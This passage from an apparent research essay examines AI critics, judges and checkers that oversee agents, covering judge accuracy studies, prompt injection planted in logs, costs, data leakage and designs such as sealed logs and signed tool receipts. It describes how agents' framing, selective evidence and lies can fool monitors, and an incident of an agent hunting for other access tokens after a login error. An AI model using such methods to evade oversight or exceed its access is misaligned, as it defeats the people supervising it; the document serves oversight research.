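| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 47 |
| Total | 127 | 76 | 99 | 102 of 126 | 109 |

Of the 127 harms, the trajectory judge and the environment judge both caught 66, the environment judge alone caught 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18.

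The trajectory judge did worst in the browser. Unlike most typed commands, a mouse click doesn't indicate its effect. In one episode, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy, and the trajectory recorded only that the agent had saved a card.

Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught came from OS-Harm. In these episodes the agent followed a harmful instruction, planted by an outsider in three cases, but left the computer unchanged. A critic that inspects only the results can't see an attempt that had no effect, so it needs some record of what the agent tried to do. A list of the agent's commands, without any explanation, might be enough.

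On the 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, and the environment and combined judges raised 14 each. On the 53 harmless browser episodes, the combined judge raised 2 false alarms and the environment judge raised none, but the environment judge gave no verdict on 26 of those episodes.

Setia and colleagues write in their abstract that the combined judge missed more harms than the environment judge. Their detailed results support this only for the browser, where the combined judge missed two harms and the environment judge missed one. Overall, the combined judge caught slightly more harms. The gap was larger when they repeated part of the OS-Harm test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The combined judge caught 24 of 31 harms and the environment judge caught 18 of 30, though the two judges covered slightly different episodes.

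The OS-Harm results are the most relevant to a critic with full access. The environment judge worked mainly from recordings of the agent's screen, which are roughly the agent's observations. The combined judge could also read the agent's reasoning and the code it had run. It caught 42 harms instead of 39, with the same number of false alarms. Because the combined judge gained both at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning, but it gives no sign that reading the reasoning made the judge less accurate.

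However, the combined judge investigated less. On OS-Harm, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls per episode, compared with 24.1 for the environment judge, even though both had to list the violations worth checking before they could open any evidence. The drop was smaller in the other two environments.

Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge with tools stops using them once it has an account of what happened. Another, less worrying possibility is that the judge needed fewer calls, since one call could return the agent's reasoning, its code and the screen together. The accuracy figures fit this second explanation, but one browser episode fits the first. In that episode, the environment judge found the harm, while the combined judge, which had the same tools and the trajectory, reported none.

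Judging the two kinds of evidence separately gave the best results. Counting an episode as harmful whenever either the trajectory judge or the environment judge flagged it would catch 109 harms. On OS-Harm, this rule raised 15 false alarms, one more than the combined judge, though running two judges costs more. Most of the advantage comes from five OS-Harm episodes, and the margins in the other environments were too small to mean much.

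Keeping the judges separate also revealed where they disagreed, which a single judge that combines the evidence can't do. Both judges gave a verdict on 147 OS-Harm episodes. They agreed on 123 and were wrong in 15% of those. Treating every disagreement as a harm gave an error rate of 20% over all 147, so a developer could reasonably send the disagreements to a person instead.

### How an account can mislead

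Setia and colleagues also tested whether wording alone could change a verdict. In each of 30 runs, an agent carried out one of two harmful tasks. One was copying a server's access log into a folder called "stolen_user_data". Within each task, the harmful command and its result were identical, and only the instructions around the command changed. The plainest version contained little more than the command, while others also included a request for a summary or a confirmation that the agent had complied. The most elaborate version added a preamble telling the agent that it was in an isolated lab and should treat every instruction as authorised.

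The trajectory judge caught four of the six harms when the instructions asked for a compliance confirmation, but only one of six when they also included the preamble. The environment judge and the combined judge caught all 30 harms across the versions.

The drop from four to one was not statistically significant with so few runs, and it came from the user's framing rather than the agent's narration. Asking the agent for a compliance confirmation instead of a one-line reply raised the judge's catches from three to four, which is no clear effect. The agent also wasn't lying in its reports. When the researchers tried to get it to confirm a deletion that had never happened, it refused.

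The judge's stated reasons also point to the framing. In the command-line and browser environments, 16 of the trajectory judge's 31 misses included a remark that the agent had done as instructed, compared with only one of its 35 correct detections. This count of phrases doesn't prove that the phrases reflect what caused the mistakes.

The combined judge read the same preamble as the trajectory judge and still caught every harm. This is encouraging for giving a critic full access, since a critic that can see the copied file doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of what happened. But the test was easy, with the stolen files in a plainly named folder.

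Invented reasoning may be more dangerous than an official-sounding preamble. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 trajectories from web tasks and left the actions and observations unchanged. This raised AI judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress misled the judges more than changing the style of the reasoning did. Better instructions and more computing power for the judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

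A critic has more reason than those judges to doubt the agent's account, but the account could still influence where it looks for problems. If the critic spends the debate testing everything the agent mentioned, it may never get to what the agent left out.

Some evidence suggests that an AI finds more faults in work when it hasn't seen how the work was produced. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPresenter*, studied agents that make presentation slides, using Gemini 3 Pro as both the agent and a separate critic. Both could see images of the finished slides, but the critic worked in a separate context, without the agent's earlier thoughts and actions. Over 300 runs, the critic reported 308 layout faults, such as overlapping elements, compared with 212 when the agent checked its own work. The critic also reported 101 display failures, such as blank slides, compared with 43.

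Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent judging its work from within the line of thought that produced it. Some of the critic's extra complaints may have been wrong, but they seem to have been useful on the whole. A smaller model's average score rose from 3.82 to 4.02 out of 5 when it trained on runs that included the critic's comments, and to 3.94 when it trained on runs without them. The experiment compares the agent's judgment of its own work with an outside critic's, so it doesn't show how much reading the agent's reasoning first would impair the critic's judgment.

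### A checker that never hears the explanation

In Claude Code, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. The agent might write, for example, that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic removes even the descriptions the agent attaches to its commands.

When Anthropic also let its checker read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the checker did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic attributes this to the longer transcript, which is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's framing. When the checker saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

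This is some evidence for withholding narration, but Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs together, so either could have caused the decline. The tool outputs are also the observations a critic needs in cases like the deleted table.

Anthropic's chosen checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. As with the preamble in the three-judge study, the misleading text sounded like permission and came from the user, so hiding the agent's narration doesn't protect against it.

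In a later experiment, Anthropic found that auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid human testers caught 13.6%. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the result provides little evidence about cases like the deleted table.

It can also be hard to tell which text is the agent's narration. When an agent delegates work in Claude Code, its instructions reach the sub-agent as a user message. A checker that saw only the sub-agent's record would mistake the first agent's words for the user's permission. To avoid this, Anthropic runs the checker when the agent delegates the task, while it is still clear whether the user or the agent chose it.

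Files create a similar difficulty for a critic with full access. In the deleted-table case, the agent might save a note that the table is unused and open it later. The tool would then return the agent's own claim as an observation. The critic would need to know the source of the text as well as its content.

### The same evidence or the same story

Suppose the agent reports, truthfully, that it searched the query log for the table's name and found nothing. The billing program does use the table, but under another name. A critic that starts with the report may repeat the agent's search, get the same result and concede, while a critic that starts with the log may notice an unfamiliar name on the first day of every month and trace it to the table. Both critics have the same evidence as the agent, but the first has also taken on the agent's idea of what to look for.

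The critic can't ignore the report, because the debate is partly about whether the report is true. A developer could instead give the critic the user's instructions, the agent's commands and the raw observations first, and have it write down its findings before it reads the report. The critic would then look for conflicts between the report and its findings. The three-judge study didn't test this arrangement, because the combined judge had to make only a plan, not record findings, before it could read the agent's reasoning.

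The reasoning could go to a separate checker that looks for signs of bad intent. Setia and colleagues' results give some support to this division, because their two separate judges together caught more harms than the combined judge did. Separating the two tasks would also make the critic's agreement count for more. A critic that has read the log for itself and still finds nothing wrong with the deletion gives the judge a second reading of the evidence, while one that has only followed the agent's account may be repeating it.

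## What does full access cost in money, security and privacy?

Suppose a developer gives the query log to a critic, the agent's reasoning to a separate checker, and excerpts from both to a judge. The developer then pays for three more AIs to read what the agent has already read, and has to trust all three with whatever the agent came across. The reading is fairly cheap, often less than a dollar per task at 2026 prices. The larger risks are that the text can mislead the AIs that read it, and that more AIs can leak any secrets and personal data it contains.

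### What a critic pays to read

Setia and colleagues recorded what their judges spent on an average OS-Harm trajectory:

| Judge's model | Judge's evidence | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Environment only | $0.51 | 91 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | Environment and trajectory | $0.27 | 59 seconds |
| DeepSeek | Environment only | $0.04 | 148 seconds |
| DeepSeek | Environment and trajectory | $0.02 | 94 seconds |

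The judge with more evidence was cheaper because it made little more than half as many tool calls. After each call, the model reprocesses the whole conversation, including the results of earlier calls, so a long investigation can cost more than reading a long document. The choice of model affected cost more than the choice of evidence did, since the DeepSeek judges cost less than a tenth as much as the GPT-4.1 judges.

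Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of agents that look for the causes of faults, lists input prices of $5 per million tokens (word fragments) for new text and $0.50 for repeated text, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. If the agent's record is 100,000 tokens long and the critic processes it 20 times during an investigation, that would cost $10 at the full price. With the discount, the first pass costs $0.50 and the other 19 cost $0.05 each, for a total of $1.45. The critic's own writing and anything its tools return would cost extra.

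Records vary widely in length. In *MCAIR* (2026), a study of methods for monitoring agents, a judge used about 1,200 tokens when it saw only the final answer and about 5,000 when it saw the full trajectory. Full access more than quadrupled the cost, but 5,000 tokens cost only two or three cents at the input prices above. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports much longer records from shopping agents. The judge used an average of 90,000 tokens per trial, and the judge and the AI that played the shopper together cost $0.59 per trial.

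The critic's reading is only part of the cost, because the agent also has to read and answer what the critic writes. In *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a second model audited agents for privacy violations while they worked. Auditing roughly doubled the tokens used per task, but the auditor used only 23–24% of the total. Most of the increase came from the agent, which now worked with the auditor's notes in its context. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) similarly found that adding planning and checking during a task multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. A debate with several rounds would use more tokens, since both debaters and the judge have to read every round.

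### Training and live use

During training, a developer can run thousands of debates in parallel and let each take several minutes, because no customer is waiting. The developer can also debate only a sample of the agent's actions. In live use, the agent has to wait for a verdict before any action it can't undo. If each debate took 90 seconds, an agent that needed 40 of them would spend an hour waiting.

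Companies make live checking affordable by checking few actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage an agent can do. The checker reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven.

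Claude Code's checker likewise ignores file reads and edits within the user's project. It first gives a one-word verdict on each remaining action, then reasons at length only about those it flags. The second pass uses almost the same input as the first, so nearly all of that input qualifies for the discount on repeated text. Anthropic describes the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per tool call. But a critic with full access would also have to read tool outputs, which this checker never does.

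Setia and colleagues consider their environment judge too expensive to run continuously. They suggest running it once on a set of test tasks and then writing cheap automatic checks for the kinds of harm it finds. Such checks can miss the same harm when an agent causes it in a different way. On the command-line tasks, where the researchers had varied details such as file names and destinations, the benchmark's own automatic checks caught 8 of 44 harms, while the environment judge caught 39.

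False alarms are also more tolerable in training than in live use. In earlier work on code review, Trębacz argues that a checker used in training can be oversensitive and can use extra information about the task. A live reviewer has to infer what the user wanted, and users will stop using it if it flags problems too often. In debate, even a training critic can be too sensitive, because often defeating honest agents weakens their incentive to behave well.

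### Text that fools both sides

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a prompt injection can reach an agent through any web page, email or tool output it retrieves. A query log could carry one too, because it records the comments people type in their queries. Suppose someone who wants the table gone runs a harmless query with a comment telling AI readers that the table is obsolete. The agent reads the log, treats the comment as true and deletes the table. A critic with full access reads the same comment. If the critic is a copy of the agent, as in the 2018 proposal, the comment will probably fool it too, and the judge will take the critic's silence as a sign that the deletion was right.

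An attacker could also plant instructions for the critic to object to everything, which would block honest work. If either debater quotes those instructions as evidence, the judge reads them too.

But a critic that can't read the text has trouble recognising the attack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a record that shows an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user. A critic needs to read the page to find out, so the text most likely to mislead the critic may also be the best evidence that someone misled the agent.

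Anthropic keeps tool outputs from its checker, while OpenAI lets its checker see the relevant ones. Anthropic also has a separate filter scan tool outputs for suspicious instructions, so that it can warn the agent. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the filter, mislead the agent, and have the resulting command approved by a checker that never saw the planted text. A full-access critic would lose that last protection because it would see the planted text too. OpenAI's checker, described in *Auto-review*, can also make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In OpenAI's tests, it rejected 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that human and AI testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

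Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude's auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. The company tried 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is only a weak argument for hiding tool outputs from the checker. The latest Claude models, running without a checker, resisted all but 0.09% of attacks on average. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full permissions and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. A checker that reads tool outputs may therefore still help, although the sandbox probably accounts for some of the difference. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

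The usual protection for a critic that must read untrusted text is a warning that the text is untrusted. Setia and colleagues instructed their OS-Harm judges to treat anything retrieved from the machine as evidence and never as an instruction, regardless of its stated source. This lets the critic see all the evidence but doesn't prevent it from obeying instructions in that evidence.

In the 50 OS-Harm episodes that tested prompt injection, the combined judge using the DeepSeek model caught all 12 harms. It raised false alarms on 7 of the 38 harmless episodes, compared with 3 for the trajectory judge. But these attacks targeted the agent, so the results are weak evidence of how the judge would respond to text written to mislead it.

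*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building a rule about evidence into its checker's software. The checker can use an agent's claim of success as a lead, but the software doesn't count a requirement as met until the checker has observed the result itself. This helps protect the checker from being misled by the agent's account of its work. It offers less protection against a false statement planted in a log, because the checker does observe the log, even if some of its contents are false.

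### Secrets and permissions

An agent that opens a settings file may read a password. If the developer copies every observation to the critic, the password enters the critic's input, the record of the debate and perhaps the judge's input. If the critic is another company's model, the password may also reach that company's servers. An attacker can steal the password from whichever copy is least protected. Some copies last long after the debate. For example, OpenAI keeps Auto-review's transcripts on the user's disk by default, so that users can study past decisions before changing their settings.

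A critic rarely needs to see the actual passwords or other secrets an agent saw. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens, which work like passwords. A critic would need to know that the agent had searched, what kind of token it found and whether it used the token. If software replaced the token with a label such as "token B" wherever it appears, the critic could still follow those events but couldn't test whether the token worked or what it unlocked.

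But the software can only remove a secret if it recognises it. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, the auditor's first stage picked out only 70.5% of the protected facts that the agent had read. These were personal details such as diagnoses and salaries, which are probably harder to recognise than passwords. Still, a filter with the same success rate would leave about three in ten secrets in the critic's copy. Removing too much is also a problem. Sheshanarayana and Goli's checkers lost 20–31% of their correct verdicts when whole parts of the record were missing, though removing a few passwords should do much less damage.

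Live tools create a different kind of risk, because they let the critic act as well as read. They can also help it catch failures. On phone tasks, Sun and colleagues' checker inspected the device after the agent had finished and accepted 7.7% of failed runs as successful, compared with 15.4% for a judge that saw only the recorded evidence. But a critic rewarded for finding faults has a reason to search everywhere, including mailboxes the task never involved. If planted text misled it, it could delete files or send messages on the attacker's behalf.

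Setia and colleagues gave their judges read-only tools. Such tools prevent the critic from deleting or changing anything, but they don't necessarily prevent leaks. A tool that only opens web pages can still send information out in the address it requests, so the developer also has to limit where the critic can connect.

Read-only tools also rule out some useful tests. In the deleted-table case, the critic couldn't restore a backup to check the table's newest row, or run the billing program to see whether it now fails. The developer could let the critic do both on a separate copy of the system, but would then have to protect another copy of the company's data.

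A critic with exactly the agent's permissions would sometimes have too little access. In Setia and colleagues' example of the emailed slide deck, the evidence of harm is an outside address on the group's membership list. If the agent could email the group but not see its members, the critic would need more access than the agent to discover the problem.

### Who else sees the users' data?

A person who asks an agent to answer an email expects the agent to read some of their mail. They may not expect a critic and a judge to read it too, or the developer's staff to read the transcript later. If the judge is human, as in many debate experiments, a stranger may see the mail before the agent replies.

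Wang and Zhang measured how much sensitive material agents come across. They built 389 tasks around invented records in email, calendars, chat and similar services. Across these tasks, they listed 1,175 facts that the agent's final message shouldn't disclose. Averaged over five models, 79.2% of these facts reached the agent's context. In 46.8% of the tasks, the agent disclosed at least one of them in its final action.

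A critic with full access would therefore receive most of the protected facts, even in tasks where the agent disclosed none. In one task, the agent had to reply to a message from the user's father in a shared chat channel, and while doing so it read legal case notes about somebody else. A critic with full access would have read those notes too. Wang and Zhang chose tasks that involve sensitive information, so the figures would probably be lower for an agent's everyday work.

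Letting a second AI read everything increases the number of systems that hold the data, but it can also protect people's privacy by reducing what outsiders learn. The auditor reduced the share of tasks with a disclosure from 46.8% to 17.8%, and the agents were almost as helpful as before. Telling the agents to be careful reduced it only to 43.0%. In the chat example, the auditor rejected a draft that addressed the father as "Dad" because it would have revealed the relationship to everyone else in the channel.

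The auditor was sometimes too cautious. When a colleague asked in a public channel about a patient's appointment, it rejected two draft replies, including one that gave only the day. The agent then sent a reply that didn't answer the question.

Developers who keep transcripts also need permission to use them. For a 2026 study of auto mode, Anthropic examined flagged sessions only from accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A developer could apply the same rule to debates, but the user's agreement doesn't cover other people whose data the agent reads, such as the father in the chat example, who had no opportunity to agree.

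A debater that argues truthfully can still disclose more than the judge needs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that, under one debate protocol, a debater can choose statements that reveal information about a separate, hidden question and still have nearly the same chance of winning. For example, a critic proving that the table was in use could choose the one log line that names a particular customer when fifty others would prove the same thing.

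### When is full access worth its cost?

This example uses invented numbers to compare the costs and benefits of full access. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful and cost $5,000 each if nobody stops them. A critic detects 60% of the harmful actions with limited access and 80% with full access. Full access adds $0.50 to the cost of each review, and a leak through the critic would cost $2 million.

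Full access then stops 20 more harmful actions, which saves $100,000, and adds $5,000 to the cost of reviewing. The net saving of $95,000 is 4.75% of the $2 million a leak would cost, so full access saves money overall as long as it raises the chance of a leak over the 10,000 actions by less than 4.75 percentage points.

This limit depends heavily on some of the numbers:

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable increase in the chance of a leak |
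|---|---|
| None | 4.75% |
| Only 720 actions need review, including all the harmful ones | 4.98% |
| Full access raises detection only to 65% | 1.00% |
| Only 0.1% of actions are harmful | 0.25% |
| Only 0.05% of actions are harmful | 0% |

Reviewing fewer actions barely changes the answer when harm is common, but when harm is rare, the cost of reviewing can cancel the whole benefit, as in the last row.

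The example leaves out false alarms. In Trębacz's formula for code review, the value of reporting a suspected bug is the expected saving if the bug is real, minus the cost of having a person check it and the expected damage if it is a false alarm. Full access may reduce false alarms, since Ghafouri's judges flagged 39% of correct runs when they saw only the agent's actions and 7% when they also saw the results. If a false alarm costs $20 and full access prevents one on a tenth of the 9,900 harmless actions, it saves another $19,800 and raises the limit to 5.74%.

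Planted text could lower the limit much more. Suppose planted text misleads the agent into 20 of the 100 harmful actions, and the same text always fools a critic with full access. That critic still catches 80% of the other 80, or 64. The critic with limited access never sees the text and catches 60% of all 100, or 60. Full access now stops only four more harmful actions, and the limit falls to 0.75%.

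A company might also reject a risk that pays for itself on average. If the agent takes 10,000 actions every week, an added risk of 4.75% per week gives a 92% chance of at least one leak within a year. And if the $2 million covers only the company's own losses, the calculation doesn't include the harm to the people whose data leaked.

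## Can a critic work with less than full access?

A company that finds full access too risky can show the critic part of the agent's evidence, or give it a way to test the agent's claims about the rest. Each approach still lets the agent get away with a different kind of lie.

### Evidence on request

The software that runs the agent can store every observation and give the critic an index listing each one's source, time and length. The critic can then open any of them. Suppose the agent made 300 observations before deleting a database table, and one entry in the index is "query log, last 200 lines". Without opening anything, the critic can object that the agent read only part of the log. If the entry instead covered the whole log, the critic could open it and search for the table's name. In either case, the critic doesn't receive the other 299 observations, which may include passwords and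 private mail.

The developer has to trust whatever compiles the index. The index must list everything, including what sub-agents saw. The agent must not write the labels, since it could call the log "routine maintenance output".

A critic will probably miss a lie if the evidence against it is in an entry that looks irrelevant. Suppose the agent had earlier opened a settings file which shows that the billing program uses the table under another name. The label "report settings, 40 lines" would give the critic no reason to open that file. A critic that may open five entries and picks them at random would choose it less than 2% of the time.

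The critic's requests also reveal what it suspects. An agent that knows the critic has opened only the log can safely lie about the settings file, so the agent should have to commit to its account before it learns what the critic has read. The critic must also be good at making requests, and some of the checkers that Sheshanarayana and Goli tested were not.

### Random inspection of a sealed log

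A critic that doesn't know where to look can open entries at random. The software first seals the record so that nobody can rewrite it once the inspection starts. It computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one remains, and stores that one out of the agent's reach. In a record of 1,024 entries, anyone can check a single entry against the final fingerprint using ten other fingerprints, without reading the other entries. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that seals a signed record of every tool call in this way. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) applies sealing to audits of single claims.

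If the agent wrote the record itself, it could have sealed a false entry, so the critic would have to compare any entry it opens with another copy, such as the one kept by the database.

If 5% of the entries in a long record are false, a critic who opens 60 at random has a 95.4% chance of finding at least one of them. But if only one entry in 1,000 is false, opening 60 gives the critic a 6% chance of finding it, and the critic would have to open 950 to have a 95% chance. The same odds apply to finding a single query from the billing program in a log of 1,000 lines.

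A 6% chance of detection may still be enough to discourage lying in training. If the developer penalises every lie it finds, the expected penalty outweighs the gain from lying once each penalty is about 16 times that gain. In live use, the penalty comes too late to prevent the loss of the table.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use random checks to decide whether to accept a claim. In their example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. Before any discussion, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as not overlapping two sessions with the same speaker. The organiser then draws requirements at random and checks each against fixed records. The organiser accepts the schedule once enough checks have passed to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below a chosen limit, and rejects it if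 any check fails or time runs out before then.

To keep the chance of missing a single unmet requirement below 5%, the organiser needs 59 random checks for a list of 20 requirements and 2,995 for a list of 1,000. Reading all 1,000 would be quicker, because random checks may draw the same requirement repeatedly. The organiser can also use some checks to follow up suspicions, but if only half are random, the review needs about twice as many in total. More checks also make an honest AI more likely to fail. If it gets 1% of its answers wrong, it passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time.

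Spot checks work much better when no single entry can decide the matter. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study one AI that reports the result of a long computation, in which it consulted an outside source such as a database or human judges. They want to avoid debate's assumptions that two AIs are equally able and that one of them is honest. They prove that if changing a small share of the source's answers can't change the result, a checker needs only a limited number of queries to the source, however long the computation is. A result that can withstand errors in 1% of the answers takes about ten times as many queries to check as one that can withstand errors in 10%.

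The claim "Most of last year's queries used other tables" is robust in this sense, but "No query used this table" is not, because a single query that did would make it false. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method with a single AI works for every computation of this type. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

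Chen and colleagues also have a method for results that depend on a single entry. It requires the database to be encoded as a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree almost everywhere, so changing one entry changes nearly all the encoded values, and the checker can catch the change with a single query. For the query log, however, someone with the genuine log would have to compute the encoded values, and the judge would have to trust that party.

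Debate's theoretical guarantees also depend on strong assumptions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) criticises the 2018 proposal for assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and notes that a later version drops this assumption but handles fewer problems.

### Repeating the observation

The critic can also rerun the agent's search or fetch the same web page. This requires no stored record and no trust in the agent, but the tool must return the same result to both. The critic should repeat only actions that change nothing, since repeating a step that sent an email would send it again.

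Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested software that fetches the pages an agent cites. The software caught 78.4% of invented sources, its lowest rate among six kinds of error. Basu attributes the low rate to websites that limit requests, block visitors from some countries or change their pages. The test used artificial errors inserted into correct answers, so the figure is only a rough guide.

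In the deleted-table case, there is no log left to search. The agent's action has also changed the environment, so any query against the table now returns an error.

When the critic repeats an observation and gets a different result, the judge has to decide whether the agent lied or the environment changed. Suppose agents misreport 10% of the pages they read, and 20% of the other pages have changed by the time the critic looks. Out of 1,000 reports, the critic finds 100 mismatches from false reports and 180 from changed pages, so only about 36% of the mismatches come from false reports. An agent that knows which evidence changes quickly can lie about that evidence and blame the change.

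Gathering the evidence again therefore works best before the agent acts. The software can hold the delete command while the critic reads the log, which still exists at that point. The critic should also choose its own searches, because rerunning the agent's would repeat any mistakes in them.

### Records signed by the tool

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the database server signs the log when sending it to the agent, the agent can't remove the billing query from its copy without invalidating the signature.

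In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and enters it in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Figuera compares the service to a notary, who witnesses an event but is independent of the person whose actions the record describes. Each receipt takes only about half a millisecond to compute.

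The receipt holds fingerprints of the agent's request and the service's answer, not the text itself, so it can confirm that the agent's copy of the query log is genuine but can't replace a lost copy.

In Basu's design, the software around the model signs the records instead, with a key that the model can't reach. Figuera objects to this kind of arrangement because whoever runs the agent could forge the records. The objection is strong for a customer who distrusts the company running the agent, but weaker for a developer supervising its own agent on its own machines, where the main concern is that the model might get the key.

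With either method, a signature proves what the tool returned, but not that the agent has shown everything relevant. The agent might present the signed result of a search that found nothing and omit the signed result of another that found the billing program. Figuera describes the same gap in the public log, whose operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests a signed statement that the list is complete, a download of the whole log, or copies in several independent logs. A service could also number its receipts for each task, so that the critic would notice if one were missing.

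None of these remedies works for a service that issues no receipts, and Figuera puts the scheme's 2026 adoption at zero. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar limit in the signatures that some AI providers already attach to tool calls. The provider can confirm that nobody has tampered with a call, but outsiders can't yet verify for themselves where it came from.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

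In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An agent that could prove claims about the query log this way wouldn't have to show the log to anyone. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that an AI can't, in general, do this for claims about confidential data when checking them depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory or a doctor's judgment.

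In one example, a company wants to convince a buyer that its secret drug molecule passes certain tests. A dishonest company could make up both a molecule and favourable results for it. The buyer can expose the fraud only by having a laboratory test the molecule, which requires knowing what the molecule is. The proof uses a simplified version in which every result is an independent random bit, so nobody can predict a result without running the test.

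Adding a critic doesn't solve the problem. If the critic also knows the secret, either debater may be dishonest and pass the secret to the judge. If only the agent knows it, the critic and the judge together are in the buyer's position.

The obstacle disappears if the laboratory signs each result. The company can then prove that it holds results the laboratory signed and that they support its claim, without revealing the results or the molecule, and the buyer can check the proof quickly. The method of Chiesa and colleagues doesn't need an honest opponent. It needs only the standard assumption that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint, and a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the key safe.

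For the deleted table, the server would sign the log, and the agent would prove that no line in it contains the table's name. The agent couldn't rely on a selective excerpt, provided that the statement it proves covers the whole log. It needs the signed log to make the proof, so it should do this before the log disappears.

The proof also covers only the statement itself. An agent can correctly prove that the table's name is absent from the log even though the billing program uses the table under another name. Somebody still has to argue that this is the wrong statement to prove, and a critic that knows the company's code could do so without seeing the log.

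### Making the agent prove its case

The judge can also ignore any observation that the agent reports but can't show, such as that the log was clean. Unlike a judge who draws conclusions from silence, this judge doesn't have to estimate how likely the agent is to have a copy.

Without the rule, an agent that has deleted a table in use can gain by inventing a clean log, because a critic that can't see the log can't refute the claim. The rule removes this incentive, because an agent that can't prove the table was unused loses the debate no matter what it says about the log.

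The rule can give the agent a good incentive even if the critic sees only what the agent shows. Suppose 800 of 1,000 deletions are right, and the agent can produce the complete, genuine log for 90% of those 800. It wins 720 debates and loses the other 80 because it has no log, even though it behaved well. It also loses all 200 debates about wrong deletions. In the earlier formula, *p* is 1 and *f* is 0.1, so behaving well raises the agent's chance of winning by 90 percentage points. If only half of the logs survive, the agent loses 400 of the 800 debates about right deletions, and the advantage falls to 50 points.

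The rule has some useful effects on an honest agent, which learns to save the log before deleting anything and to leave the table alone if it can't save the log. But the agent also loses when the server overwrites the log early or other software clears the agent's working context. A fairer version would have the developer's software save the copies and apply the rule only to observations that the software should have saved.

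A developer might prefer to call a debate inconclusive when the evidence is gone. But if an agent is penalized less for an inconclusive debate than for a defeat, an agent that has wrongly deleted a table has a reason to delay the debate until the server overwrites the log.

Requiring evidence for every claim would exclude many true ones. In Basu's test, 71.2% of the claims without a supporting tool result were correct, though these came from the models' general knowledge rather than from private observations.

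The rule also covers only evidence the agent relies on. An agent can show a clean log and never mention the settings file that gives the table's other name. The critic would need something like an index to learn that the agent had opened that file.

### A trusted critic inside the boundary

The company can restrict what the critic reports instead of what it sees. The critic runs on the company's own systems and reads everything the agent saw, but it may send the judge only one of three answers: the record supports the agent's claim, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it.

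One such answer can carry at most 1.6 bits of information, so it reveals very little about the company's customers. The limit gives less protection over many debates, because a critic could use 1,000 answers to leak nearly 200 bytes, enough for several passwords.

The judge, however, receives a verdict without evidence. A critic rewarded for winning could report a contradiction every time, and the judge could not tell which reports were true. The developer therefore has to trust the critic to be honest as well as discreet, or have an auditor with the same access review a sample of its reports.

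A simple checker program inside the boundary could check some of the critic's claims for the judge. For example, the critic could cite line 613 of the log, the checker would confirm that the line contains the table's name, and the judge would receive only the confirmation. But the checker can confirm only the kinds of facts its designers anticipated. If the billing program uses another name for the table, the critic would have to explain the connection, and the rules may not let it send an explanation.

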